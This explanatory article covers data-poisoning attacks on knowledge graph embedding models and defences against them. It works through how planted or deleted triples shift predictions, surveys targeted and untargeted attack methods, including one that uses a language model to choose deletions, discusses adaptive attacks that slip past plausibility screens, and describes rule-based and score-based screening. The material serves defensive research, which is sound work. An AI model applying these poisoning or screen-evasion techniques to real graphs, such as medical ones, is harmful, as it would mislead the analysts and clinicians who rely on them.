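# Defending knowledge graph embedding models against adversarial attacks

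## How knowledge graph embedding models work and where they can be attacked

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its nodes stand for things such as people, drugs or cities, and each labelled arrow from one node to another stands for one fact. Examples include Wikidata, the store of structured facts behind Wikipedia, and the medical databases that researchers build by running software over millions of journal articles. These graphs have gaps, which a knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model uses machine learning to fill. It assigns a vector, which is a list of numbers, to every node and every kind of arrow, and computes from the vectors how plausible a missing fact is. The model learns these vectors from the facts already in the graph, so someone who can add or remove facts can change its predictions. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang,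 Zheng and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first studies of such attacks, and researchers have developed defences alongside the attacks.

### Triples and plausibility scores

Researchers write each fact in a knowledge graph as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A small invented graph with nine entities, three relations and eight triples is enough to show how embedding models work.

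| Birthplaces | Cities | Citizenships |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, born_in, Lyon) | (Lyon, city_in, France) | missing |
| (Ben, born_in, Turin) | (Turin, city_in, Italy) | (Ben, citizen_of, Italy) |
| (Chie, born_in, Kyoto) | (Kyoto, city_in, Japan) | (Chie, citizen_of, Japan) |

The graph lacks Ana's citizenship. Link prediction is the task of filling in such missing facts. Given the query (Ana, citizen_of, ?), the model scores how plausible each entity is as the answer and ranks the entities by score. A human reader would guess France, based on the other two people. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) points out that birth in a Greek city does not always imply Greek nationality, so a model has to treat such regularities as probabilistic.

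KGE models differ mainly in their scoring formula. The simplest is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It treats a relation as a step through vector space. If (h, r, t) is true, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the tail's vector. The score is the negative of the distance between that sum and the tail's vector, so a higher score means the triple is more plausible.

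*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) presents DistMult, which multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors entry by entry, instead of adding them, and then sums the products. Because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, DistMult gives (Lyon, city_in, France) and (France, city_in, Lyon) the same score. ComplEx, by Trouillon and colleagues, fixes this with complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, a multiple of i, the square root of −1. It flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part before multiplying and keeps the real part of the result. In one dimension, for example, head 1, relation i and tail i give a score of 1, and swapping the head and tail gives −1.

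*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also uses complex numbers but makes each relation a rotation. With the same three numbers, the relation rotates the head a quarter circle, exactly onto the tail. Applying the same rotation to the tail gives a point 2 units from the head.

Sun and colleagues compared the four formulas by the regularities each can represent.

| Model | Plausibility score of (h, r, t) | Symmetry | Antisymmetry | Inversion | Composition |
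|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DistMult | sum of hᵢ · rᵢ · tᵢ | yes | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | real part of the sum of hᵢ · rᵢ · conjugate(tᵢ) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RotatE | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, each rᵢ of length 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Here ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Marriage is a symmetric relation, and parenthood is an antisymmetric one. "Parent of" and "child of" are inverses. Composition chains two relations into a third, as when a person's birthplace and the country it is in together suggest the person's citizenship. These regularities make link prediction possible, but they also let a false triple affect predictions about other facts. For example, a model that captures composition can predict a false citizenship from a false birthplace.

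### Training against generated false triples

A knowledge graph lists only facts that somebody, or some program, took to be true. To learn what an implausible triple looks like the model also needs false ones, and the training procedure makes them up. Bordes and colleagues replaced either the head or the tail of each training triple with a random entity, so that (Ben, born_in, Turin) might yield (Ben, born_in, Japan). For each pair of a true triple and its corrupted copy, the training loss is

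max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is a distance, the primes mark the corrupted triple and γ is a margin that the researcher sets. If the corrupted triple already misses by at least γ more than the true one, the loss is zero and the pair changes nothing. Otherwise a small step moves the vectors so that the true triple fits better and the corrupted one worse. The procedure also rescales every entity vector to length 1 on each pass, since training could otherwise reduce the loss just by inflating the vectors.

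Later models kept this scheme and varied the loss. Sun and colleagues observed that most random corruptions soon become obviously false and the model learns nothing from them, so they weighted each corrupted triple by how plausible the current model scores it. They called this self-adversarial negative sampling, although it involves no attacker and does not defend against one. *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses another common procedure, KvsAll, in all its experiments. For each pair of head and relation, KvsAll scores all entities at once and compares the scores with labels, which are 1 for every entity that completes a triple in the graph and 0 for every other entity.

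These procedures treat a triple as true or false based on whether it is in the training set, without checking whether the fact is correct. They therefore treat a planted triple the same way as a real one. If an attacker deletes a real triple, the model loses a true example, and the procedure may also generate that triple as a false example and push its score down.

### Measuring accuracy by rank

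Researchers test a model on true triples held back from training. They hide the head of each triple and check where the model ranks the correct entity, then do the same with the tail.

Ranking is more complicated when a query has several right answers. Suppose the graph had a fourth person, Dan, and the held-back triple were (Dan, citizen_of, Italy). For the query (?, citizen_of, Italy), the model might well rank Ben first and Dan second. It would be unfair to count this as an error, because Ben is also correct. Bordes and colleagues introduced the filtered ranking that is now standard. Before checking Dan's rank, the tester removes every other entity that would complete the query to form a triple in the training, validation or test data. This removes Ben, so Dan moves up to first place.

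Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and Hits@k summarize these ranks. MRR is the average of 1/rank over all test queries, and Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. If Dan's query has filtered rank 1 and three other queries have filtered ranks 2, 4 and 20, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.45, Hits@1 is 0.25, Hits@3 is 0.5 and Hits@10 is 0.75. Without filtering, Dan's query would have rank 2 and the MRR would fall to 0.325.

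Both numbers are averages over a whole test set, so they hardly change when an attack targets a few chosen predictions, and a defender watching them could miss it. FB15k-237, a standard benchmark taken from the Freebase knowledge graph, has 20,466 test triples and so 40,932 queries. An attack that moves a single correct answer from first place to last lowers the MRR by less than 0.00003. MRR is a reasonable measure of an untargeted attack, which aims to reduce overall accuracy.

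### How one false triple changes an answer

TransE in two dimensions is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose training on the invented graph has produced these vectors:

| Person | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (0, 0) | Lyon (0, 1) | France (1, 2) |
| Ben (4, 0) | Turin (4, 1) | Italy (5, 2) |
| Chie (8, 0) | Kyoto (8, 1) | Japan (9, 2) |

The relation vectors are (0, 1) for born_in, (1, 1) for city_in and (1, 2) for citizen_of. All eight triples fit exactly. For example, adding city_in to Lyon gives (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2), the vector for France. For the query (Ana, citizen_of, ?), the model computes (0, 0) + (1, 2) = (1, 2). France is at distance 0, Italy at 4 and Japan at 8, so the model answers France.

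An attacker now adds one triple, (Ana, born_in, Kyoto), which misses by 8 with the old vectors. The corrupted copy (Ana, born_in, Turin) misses by 4, so with a margin of 1 the loss is 1 + 8 − 4 = 5, and the next round of training will change the vectors. To keep the arithmetic short, we move only Ana's vector, use squared distances, and leave out both the length-1 rule and the corrupted triples. The true birthplace pulls Ana's vector towards Lyon minus born_in, which is (0, 0), while the false one pulls it towards Kyoto minus born_in, which is (8, 0). The sum of squared distances is smallest at the midpoint, (4, 0).

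The same query now gives (4, 0) + (1, 2) = (5, 2), which is exactly Italy's position. France is 4 units away and has dropped from first place to joint seventh. The planted triple does not include France, Italy or citizenship, so a reviewer who checked only statements about Ana's citizenship would find nothing wrong.

Real training moves all the vectors at once, but attackers make a similar simplification. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) planned their attacks on the assumption that a few injected facts barely change the vectors of distant entities, and found that this works well on large graphs.

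Ana is an easy target because only one true triple constrains her vector. If m true triples all agreed on (0, 0), the false one would shift the vector by 8/(m + 1). With four true triples, the shift is 1.6 and France stays first. Real triples seldom agree this closely, but the arithmetic also explains why attackers usually try to move entities rather than relations. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a relation takes part in far more facts than an entity does, so a few edits barely change its vector. Deletion works on the same principle. If the attacker removed (Ana, born_in, Lyon), no true triple would constrain Ana's vector, and the answer would depend on the vector's random starting position and the corrupted triples.

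### Training triples, queries and stored vectors

Changing the training triples, as in the example, is called poisoning. Two other kinds of attack require different access and different defences.

One point of attack is the query. A plain link prediction query leaves little room for interference, but many systems answer compound questions that a person assembles from evidence. Xi and colleagues give the example of a security analyst who observes unknown malware and asks the graph how to stop malware that attacks a certain software package and floods networks with traffic. The malware's author can influence that question without touching the graph by making the program show an extra symptom typical of some other malware. The analyst then asks about the wrong thing and can get a useless remedy even when the graph and the model are intact. Xi and colleagues call this query misguiding, and they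 also studied attackers who combine it with poisoning.

The other point of attack is the stored vectors. Someone with write access to the server that holds the model could change Ana's vector from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and get Italy as the answer without changing any triples. Such an embedding perturbation requires a break-in or an insider, whereas poisoning may require only an account on a public website. Kapoor and colleagues tested both random noise on the vectors and random changes to the triples. They also inverted training labels, which is a large edit. On WN18RR, a benchmark with 86,835 training triples, inverting the labels of one head–relation pair has the effect of adding more than 40,000 false triples.

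The three also take effect at different times. A changed vector or misleading evidence affects the next query, but a planted triple has no effect on the model until somebody retrains or updates it. While the operator serves the old vectors, Ana's vector stays at (0, 0) and the model still answers France, although a user who reads the graph directly will see the false birthplace at once. A defender can use this delay to examine the new triple, hold it back or look for a second source.

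The length of the interval depends on the operator. With a monthly rebuild, an edit waits about two weeks on average. In cybersecurity the wait may be much shorter, because threat reports are useful only if they enter the graph quickly, as Xi and colleagues note. The need for speed that leads operators to use open sources therefore also leaves less time to check them.

Retraining the model with and without each new triple and comparing the answers is computationally infeasible for large graphs with many possible edits, according to *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Even the paper's study of edits made in bulk, on seven benchmark graphs of modest size, took 5,082 separate experiments. A defence that works as edits arrive therefore needs a sign of harm that takes less computation to obtain.

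### Who can write to a graph, and who relies on it

Almost anyone can edit some knowledge graphs. Wikidata has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*, and the directory Civic Tech Guide lists about 2.35 billion edits and some 25,000 recent contributors as of May 2025. Researchers often train link prediction models on graphs drawn from Wikidata or DBpedia, another publicly editable source. Memariani and colleagues list extraction errors, vandalism and deliberate manipulation as ways false facts get into such graphs. Freebase, the source of several benchmarks, also accepted contributions from individual users.

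Other graphs have no human editor to check facts before they are added. Software reads documents and turns sentences into triples, so anyone who can publish a document can propose a fact. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from about 3.8 million medical papers. Many such pipelines also collect preprints, which authors post before peer review. A person who wants to promote a drug could upload a fabricated paper and wait for the next update. When Yang and colleagues added one false link between a drug and a disease to their graph, the share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%.

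Curation reduces this exposure but does not remove it. Biomedical graphs have traditionally relied on trusted sources, but Xi and colleagues argue that the graphs' growing size pushes curators towards third-party datasets, which contain errors.

The consequences of an attack depend on how the model is used. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2024), in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, list wrong answers from question-answering systems, recommendations that favour a planted product, and false facts passed on to other databases. In threat hunting and clinical decision support, an analyst or a doctor may act on the top-ranked answer. Drug researchers use graph predictions at an earlier stage, to decide which existing drugs to test against a new disease. *Bridging data and discovery*, a 2026 survey of knowledge graphs in science, describes TxGNN, a model that makes such predictions for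 more than 17,000 diseases, including some with no known treatment. A false link there would more likely waste a laboratory's time than harm a patient directly, because a candidate drug still has to pass trials.

### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments on attacks and defences use a few public graphs with fixed training, validation and test sets. Four of them recur.

| Graph | Entities | Relations | Training / validation / test triples | Training triples per entity | Appearances per entity |
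|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 135 | 46 | 5,216 / 652 / 661 | 38.6 | 96.7 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 / 17,535 / 20,466 | 18.7 | 42.7 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 22,411 | 43 | 50,314 / 3,763 / 3,746 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 / 3,034 / 3,134 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

UMLS contains medical concepts, FB15k-237 contains general knowledge from Freebase, and WN18RR contains relations between word meanings from the dictionary database WordNet. NELL-995-h100 is a subset of NELL-995, a collection of facts that a program extracted automatically. The last two columns both measure density, and papers report either one. Kapoor and colleagues divide the number of training triples by the number of entities. Memariani and colleagues count how often an entity appears at either end of a triple across the training, validation and test sets, so their figures are more than twice as high. Kapoor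 and colleagues also list 22 relations for WN18RR, while Sun and colleagues and Memariani and colleagues both list 11.

FB15k-237 and WN18RR are cleaned versions of FB15k and WN18, the older benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks. The older graphs contained many pairs of inverse relations, so a model could often answer a test query by reversing a training triple. This was possible for almost 81% of the test triples in FB15k. These pairs may explain part of the success of an attack or defence on FB15k, and results on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

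Graph density matters when interpreting any result. In WN18RR, an average entity appears in four to five triples and an average relation in about 8,450, so one false triple is a large part of the evidence about an entity but a negligible part for a relation. In UMLS, the average entity appears nearly a hundred times. Based on the arithmetic in the worked example, a single planted triple should do more damage in WN18RR than in UMLS, although averages hide the difference between a well-connected entity and one with a single triple.

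Another limit of the benchmarks is their size. Wikidata has roughly 8,000 times as many items as FB15k-237 has entities, so a check that takes seconds on FB15k-237 may be impractical on Wikidata. The benchmarks are also frozen snapshots, with no record of who added a triple or when. They can show whether a defence finds a false triple, but not whether it would have done so before the next retraining.

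## Measuring the damage an attacker can do

Every defence against poisoning takes computing time and often reduces accuracy, so a defender first needs to know how much harm an attacker could do to an undefended model. Researchers measure this by training a model on a clean graph, changing some triples, training again with the same settings and comparing the two sets of rankings. A few small choices in this procedure can make a weak attack look strong or a useless defence look effective.

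### Setting up the test

The test must specify the attacker. The defender tracks the ranks of the attacker's chosen answers for a targeted attack and the MRR for an untargeted one. The chosen answers can include answers to compound queries, which Xi and colleagues attacked with a method called ROAR.

The defender has to decide what to assume the attacker can see and change. A white-box attacker knows the model's formula and its vectors, while a black-box attacker knows only the graph, or the scores that the model returns. A Wikidata editor can add and remove statements, but someone who plants fabricated papers for an extraction program to read can only add triples, so the operator of that program learns little from testing a deletion attack.

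Attack budgets are easy to underestimate when they are given as percentages. FB15k-237 has 272,115 training triples, so a budget of 2% allows about 5,442 changes, 4% about 10,885 and 6% about 16,327. At one edit a minute, a person would need about 90 hours to use up the smallest of these, so budgets of this size suit an automated editing program or a corrupted data source better than a lone vandal. Budgets for targeted attacks are usually one or two triples per target.

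Training starts from random vectors and generates random false triples, so two runs on the same graph give slightly different models. A seed is the number that fixes those random choices. The defender trains a clean model and an attacked model under each of several seeds, computes for each seed

relative drop = 100 × (clean MRR − attacked MRR) / clean MRR

and averages the results. Using the same seeds on both sides allows a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is large compared with its variation from seed to seed.

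The test also needs a control, with the same number of edits of the same kind chosen at random. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) took as targets 100 test triples that a model ranked first, so their MRR was 1.00, and deleted one random triple per target from anywhere in FB15k-237. After retraining, the targets' MRR fell to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the model, although less than 0.04% of the training data had been deleted. So few scattered deletions can hardly have caused this drop. More likely, many targets had ranked first partly by luck, which the new training run did not repeat. The best attack on DistMult lowered the MRR to 0.56, which is 44% below the original model but only 18% below the random control's 0.68.

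Filtered ranking can hide damage too. Suppose the attacker plants (Ana, citizen_of, Italy) and the tester builds the filter from the poisoned graph. The filter then treats Italy as another correct answer and removes it from the ranking. France, the true answer, moves up, and the attack seems to have failed. The tester therefore has to build the filter from the clean graph.

Finally, the defender repeats everything with the defence switched on. One budget and six seeds require 36 training runs in total, because the defender trains on a clean, a randomly edited and an attacked graph, each with and without the defence.

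### How the main attacks choose triples

An attacker cannot test every possible edit, because each test would take a training run. In FB15k-237, a triple added about a given head entity can use any of 237 relations and 14,541 tail entities, which gives about 3.4 million combinations. Attack methods therefore guess which edits matter without testing them all.

The earliest method, by Zhang and colleagues, used the model's gradients to find the direction in which moving an entity's vector lowers the target triple's score fastest. They then rated each candidate triple for addition by how much better it would fit the moved vector than the current one. In the invented graph, suppose the attacker wants to move Ana from (0, 0) to (4, 0), where France no longer fits as her citizenship. The triple (Ana, born_in, Turin) misses by 4 now and would fit exactly after the move. With equal weights on the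 new and current scores, its rating is 0 − (−4) = 4. For deletions, they looked for triples that fit the current vector well and the moved one badly.

Zhang and colleagues also described an indirect version, which edits facts about entities several steps away from the target so that the effect spreads to it along a path. A defender who checks only facts about the target misses these edits, and the number of facts to check grows exponentially with the number of steps.

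Other researchers asked which training triples a prediction depends on. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) estimated this with an attack called CRIAGE, which works only for some models. Bhardwaj and colleagues borrowed several measures from research on explaining machine-learning models. The most elaborate is the influence function,

φ(z, x) = g(z) · H⁻¹ g(x)

where z is the target triple, x is a training triple, g is the gradient of the training loss on a triple and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It estimates how much the prediction on z would change if x were missing. A much simpler measure compares the two triples directly. For DistMult, it multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors entry by entry, skips the final sum, and takes the cosine of the angle between the results for z and x. On WN18RR the influence function needed 4,752 seconds to pick deletions for 100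 targets and cut DistMult's MRR on them to 0.28. The cosine needed 0.07 seconds and cut it to 0.25. To add a triple instead, the researchers took the most influential one and swapped one of its entities for the least similar entity in the graph.

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes a second attack from the same group, which exploits the regularities that models learn. The attacker chooses a wrong answer as a decoy and raises it above the right one. To raise Italy as Ana's citizenship, the attacker plants the reversed triple (Italy, citizen_of, Ana). DistMult ignores direction, so (Ana, citizen_of, Italy) rises as well. Attacks through symmetry, like this one, did best overall. Attacks through composition backfired on TransE, where they raised the targets' MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53. The symmetry attack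 has an obvious weakness, because a defender's rule that only people can have a citizenship would reject the planted triple.

Xiaoyu You and colleagues removed that weakness in *MaSS* (2023). Their attack plants a path of believable facts that together suggest a false one, and it needs no access to the model. For example, planting (Ana, born_in, Turin) suggests that she is an Italian citizen, because the graph already places Turin in Italy. According to their analysis, the attack succeeds more often when the triples on the path are more plausible.

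These attacks all aim at chosen predictions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, instead tried to lower overall accuracy. A program first learns rules from the graph, such as "a person born in a city is a citizen of that city's country", and gives each a confidence value. The deletion attack removes triples that high-confidence rules support. The addition attack takes low-confidence rules, corrupts them further by swapping one relation for a related one, and adds triples that follow from the corrupted rules. Zhao and colleagues also adapted two of the older targeted attacks by aiming them at randomly chosen training triples. On WN18RR, deletions chosen this way did less damage than random deletions to six of the seven models, so a strong targeted attack can be a poor test of how well a model's overall accuracy withstands attack.

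*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which triple to delete. A filter first reduces the triples around the target to a short list, then Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, picks one and explains why. In one example, the target triple records that "feverish" is a derived form of "pyrexia", a medical word for fever, and the language model deletes the reverse triple, which records "pyrexia" as a derived form of "feverish". The attacker needs the graph and descriptions of its entities, but not access to the embedding model.

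Most of these papers report results for DistMult on WN18RR. The targets and budgets differ between papers, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Attack | Edit | Budget | Clean MRR | After random edits | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, 2019 | deletion | 1 per target | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| CRIAGE, 2019 | deletion | 1 per target | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
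| Influence (cosine), 2021 | deletion | 1 per target | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Influence (cosine), 2021 | addition | 1 per target | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Symmetry, 2021 | addition | up to 2 per target | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Logical rules, 2024 | deletion | 10% | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 |
| Logical rules, 2024 | addition | 10% | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| Language model, 2025 | deletion | 1 per target | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
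| Language model, 2025 | addition | 1 per target | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The first two rows come from reruns by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The gradient-based attack failed on DistMult but worked on TransE, where it cut the MRR to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for random edits. The table lists both deletions and additions for two targeted methods, and for both methods, deleting one triple did far more harm than adding one. The sparseness of WN18RR also helps the attacker. On the denser FB15k-237, deletions chosen by the language model left DistMult at 0.65, almost the same as the 0.66 after random deletions.

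### Which score range does the most damage

Each of these attacks is based on a theory about which triples matter. Two 2026 studies from Paderborn University tested this more directly by damaging different parts of the training data in turn.

In the larger study, *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues assumed an attacker who can see only the model's plausibility scores. They ranked all the training triples by score and divided them into ten equal bands. Working on one band at a time, they picked triples amounting to 2%, 4% or 6% of the whole training set and replaced the head, relation or tail of each at random. As a control, they made the same number of replacements anywhere in the graph. Each band in FB15k-237 holds about 27,200 triples, so corrupting 6% of the training set means corrupting three-fifths of a band.

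The study covered eight models and five graphs, with six seeds per setting and 9,792 runs in all. Four of the graphs were described earlier. The fifth, KINSHIP, is a very dense graph of family ties with only 104 entities. The table shows the average percentage drop in MRR at the 6% budget for four of the models, first for random edits and then for the most damaging band.

| Graph | DistMult | ComplEx | RotatE | DualE |
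|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 8.4 / 13.3 | 9.8 / 12.5 | 6.5 / 8.5 | 11.1 / 13.1 |
| UMLS | 14.7 / 16.5 | 14.9 / 16.9 | 10.1 / 6.3 | 15.9 / 19.0 |
| FB15k-237 | 8.2 / 12.4 | 6.6 / 11.8 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.5 / 8.8 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.9 / 11.9 | 6.3 / 13.9 | 5.2 / 9.0 | 4.3 / 11.7 |
| WN18RR | 12.2 / 13.5 | 17.2 / 25.8 | 6.9 / 14.6 | 30.9 / 44.5 |

The largest drop in the study was 44.5%, for DualE, a model that combines rotation with translation. Random edits alone caused a 30.9% drop, so choosing the band added 13.6 percentage points. At the 2% budget the gap was much wider, 37.7% against 1.3%. However, the drop at 4% was smaller than at 2%, which suggests that DualE's training on WN18RR is unstable. Most other drops in the study were between 5% and 20%.

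The comparison favours the attack because the worst of ten bands is compared with a single control. If the choice of band made no difference, the random edits would be the most damaging of the eleven options about one time in eleven. The attack would then do more damage than the random edits in about 109 of the study's 120 comparisons by chance, and it did so in 115. The location of the damage is better evidence that the choice of band matters, because chance alone would have scattered the statistically significant drops across the bands. In the three denser graphs, these drops cluster in the upper bands, though less often in the very highest, and in the two sparse graphs they shift towards the lower ones. A defender who repeats the test can avoid the bias by finding the worst band with some seeds and measuring its damage with others.

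### Which margins matter

Raw scores are hard to compare across relations, because each query has its own range of scores. In the second study, *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues therefore compared each true answer with the wrong answers to the same query. For a training triple (h, r, t), the model scores every entity as a possible tail. The boundary b is the score that 99% of the entities not listed as correct fall below, and

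margin(h, r, t) = score(h, r, t) − b

In the invented graph, Italy fits the query (Ben, citizen_of, ?) exactly, and the strongest wrong answer, Turin, misses by 1.4. With so few entities, the boundary lies close to Turin, so the margin is roughly 1.4. A positive margin is a looser standard in a large graph. In FB15k-237, about 145 wrong entities can outrank the true one while the margin stays positive, compared with about one in UMLS.

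The researchers sorted the training triples by margin and deleted triples from the bottom, the top or one of three regions in between, with budgets from 2% to 10%. In separate runs they added triples by keeping the head and relation of a training triple and taking a new tail from a chosen region. They tested six models on seven graphs and compared each choice of region with random edits.

The most damaging deletions often came from the three middle regions and seldom from either end. At a 10% budget, the worst deletions reduced DistMult's MRR by 24.7% on UMLS and 17.1% on FB15k-237. Memariani and colleagues suggest that deleting the triples with the lowest margins does little harm because the model has barely learned them, and that other facts support the triples with the highest margins. Triples in the middle affect the rankings and have less support from other facts. The 5,082 experiments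 include only one run per setting, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

Additions behaved differently. Triples with low margins did the most harm, because they force the model to accept answers that contradict what it has learned. Triples with the highest margins often improved accuracy. At a 2% budget, the best choice of additions raised ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR by 15.1%. Some of these triples, though treated as false, were probably true facts missing from the graph.

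In half of the perturbed runs, triples were chosen without the target model's scores, using their average margin rank across other models instead. The patterns were broadly the same. An operator therefore can't rely on hiding scores as a defence, because an attacker with a copy of the graph can train substitute models and get much of the same information from them.

### Plausibility and influence

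Both studies show that a triple's plausibility, meaning how well it fits the trained model, is a poor predictor of its influence, meaning how much the model's rankings would change without it. Influence depends on what other evidence the graph contains.

In the invented graph, the triples (Ana, born_in, Lyon) and (Ben, born_in, Turin) both fit exactly and have the same score, but deleting them has different effects. If an attacker deletes Ben's birthplace, the triple for his citizenship still fixes his vector at (4, 0) and nothing changes. Ana's birthplace is the only fact about her, so deleting it leaves the model's answer to chance.

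Memariani and colleagues also use this to explain why density shifts the vulnerable region, though they did not measure the support behind each triple. In a dense graph such as UMLS, a low-scoring triple has often been outweighed by other facts about the same entities, so corrupting it does little harm. The harm comes from corrupting well-learned triples that have somewhat less support than the very best ones. In a sparse graph such as WN18RR, a triple may score low because it involves a rare entity that the model has learned little about, yet it may be half of what the graph records about that entity. Replacing it removes that evidence and adds a false fact.

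The two studies do not fully agree about sparse graphs. The first found the greatest damage mostly at low to middle scores, while the second often found it at middle margins. One study used replacements and the other used deletions, and a triple with a low score overall can have a moderate margin within its own query.

If a defender with limited time for review sorts triples by score and checks the bottom of the list, they will protect the wrong facts in a dense graph. Counting how many other triples mention the same entities takes very little computation and is a better guide to the damage a false edit could do.

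### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks described so far are designed without considering any defence. A real attacker may well know about the defence, either because the operator has published it or because the attacker can infer it from rejected edits. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses this knowledge to search for the most damaging edits that will get past the defence.

The best evidence that defences need to be tested with attacks designed for them comes from graph neural networks, related models that compute each node's representation from those of its neighbours. Researchers had proposed dozens of defences for these models, but had tested most of them only with attacks designed for undefended models. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) designed new attacks for seven popular defences. Against these attacks, most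 of the defences performed no better than an undefended model, or only slightly better. One common type of defence deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features. This stops an attacker who adds such links, but an attacker who knows the rule can add links between similar nodes instead.

The same could happen to a screen that discards triples with low plausibility scores. It would probably do well against the random replacements in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, many of which are obvious nonsense. An attacker could try to evade it with a method that Memariani and colleagues suggest, deleting a real triple and adding a false one that scores highly. This would limit the damage, since the additions with the highest margins rarely caused the largest drops in MRR, so the screen might protect overall accuracy fairly well even from an adaptive attacker. It would do much less to protect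 a single answer, because it would not discard a path of believable facts like those in *MaSS*. It would also miss deletions, which leave no triple to inspect.

To run an adaptive test, the defender gives the simulated attacker the defence's code and thresholds and lets it search for edits that pass. Edits that the defence rejects still count towards the budget.

### Errors that make a defence look good

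Some evaluations use random noise in place of an attacker, which can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues added random false triples to WN18RR, equal in number to 10% of the training set, DistMult's MRR barely changed, from 0.393 to 0.396. The same number of triples from corrupted rules lowered it to 0.244. A defender who had tested only random noise would have concluded that DistMult needed no protection. Random edits are still useful as a control and as a model of honest mistakes.

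Another error is to leave out accuracy on the clean graph. Suppose an attack lowers an undefended model's MRR from 0.40 to 0.30 and a defended model's from 0.28 to 0.27. The defence seems to have reduced the drop from 25% to under 4%, yet the defended model is worse even under attack. Real defences can also lower clean accuracy. Randomly deleting 10% of the triples in WN18RR lowered DistMult's MRR by almost a tenth, so a screen that wrongly discards that many good triples would do similar harm even without an attack.

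Results from a single seed can overstate or understate the damage. In *Mind The Margins*, the most damaging deletions from FB15k-237 reduced the MRR of one model, Keci, by 10.1% at a 2% budget, then by 7.8%, 23.7%, 12.3% and 60.9% as the budget rose to 10%. An attacker who deletes more triples should not do less damage, so much of this variation is probably noise. The same 60.9% drop appears in the half of the study that used other models to choose the triples. Random deletion is the only method the two halves share, so the largest drop in the study probably came from the control. With one run per setting, a defender cannot tell whether those random deletions happened to remove something important or the training run went badly.

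## Screening a graph for false triples before training

The most direct defence is to screen the whole graph before each training run, because a planted triple cannot harm a model that never trains on it. A program scores every triple for signs of error, and the operator removes the most suspicious ones or passes them to a reviewer. Most screening tools come from research on data quality, where researchers look for honest mistakes.

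Precision and recall measure how well a screening tool works. Precision is the share of flagged triples that are false, and recall is the share of false triples that the tool flags. If a graph contains 200 false triples and a tool flags 100 triples, 80 of them false, its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.40.

### Rules and entity types

The simplest screen is a list of rules, written in a language such as SHACL or ShEx. A typical rule might require citizen_of to link a person to a country, which would block the reversed citizenship triple in the symmetry attack by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Most such rules take little computation to check, and a reviewer can see why a triple failed.

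A rule like this works only if the graph records what type of thing each entity is. Senaratne, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection and Classification in Knowledge Graphs*, note that many graphs lack this information and that some have no rules either. Their screening system, SEKA, guesses an entity's type from its name or, if that fails, uses the type of most other entities in the same position. When nearly every tail of livesIn is a place, for example, a date in that position is probably a mistake. An older tool, SDValidate, also uses statistics to flag triples whose entity types are unusual for the relation.

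None of these checks can catch a false triple whose entities have the right types for its relation. For example, (Ana, born_in, Kyoto) passes even if Ana was born elsewhere, because it links a person to a city. Attackers can select for such triples in advance. ROAR, the attack on compound queries by Xi and colleagues, considers a false triple only if the graph already uses the same relation between entities of those two categories.

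### Plausibility scores

Another screen uses an embedding model to check its own training data. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, an earlier version of the ROAR study. The defender trains a model on the complete graph, scores every triple, removes the fixed percentage with the worst scores and trains again. This needs one extra training run but no rules, types or outside data.

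The model has already learned from the false triples when it scores them, which weakens the screening. In the invented graph, the false birthplace Kyoto moves Ana to (4, 0), so adding born_in gives (4, 1). That point is 4 units from both Lyon and Kyoto, so the true and false birthplaces have the same score and no threshold can separate them.

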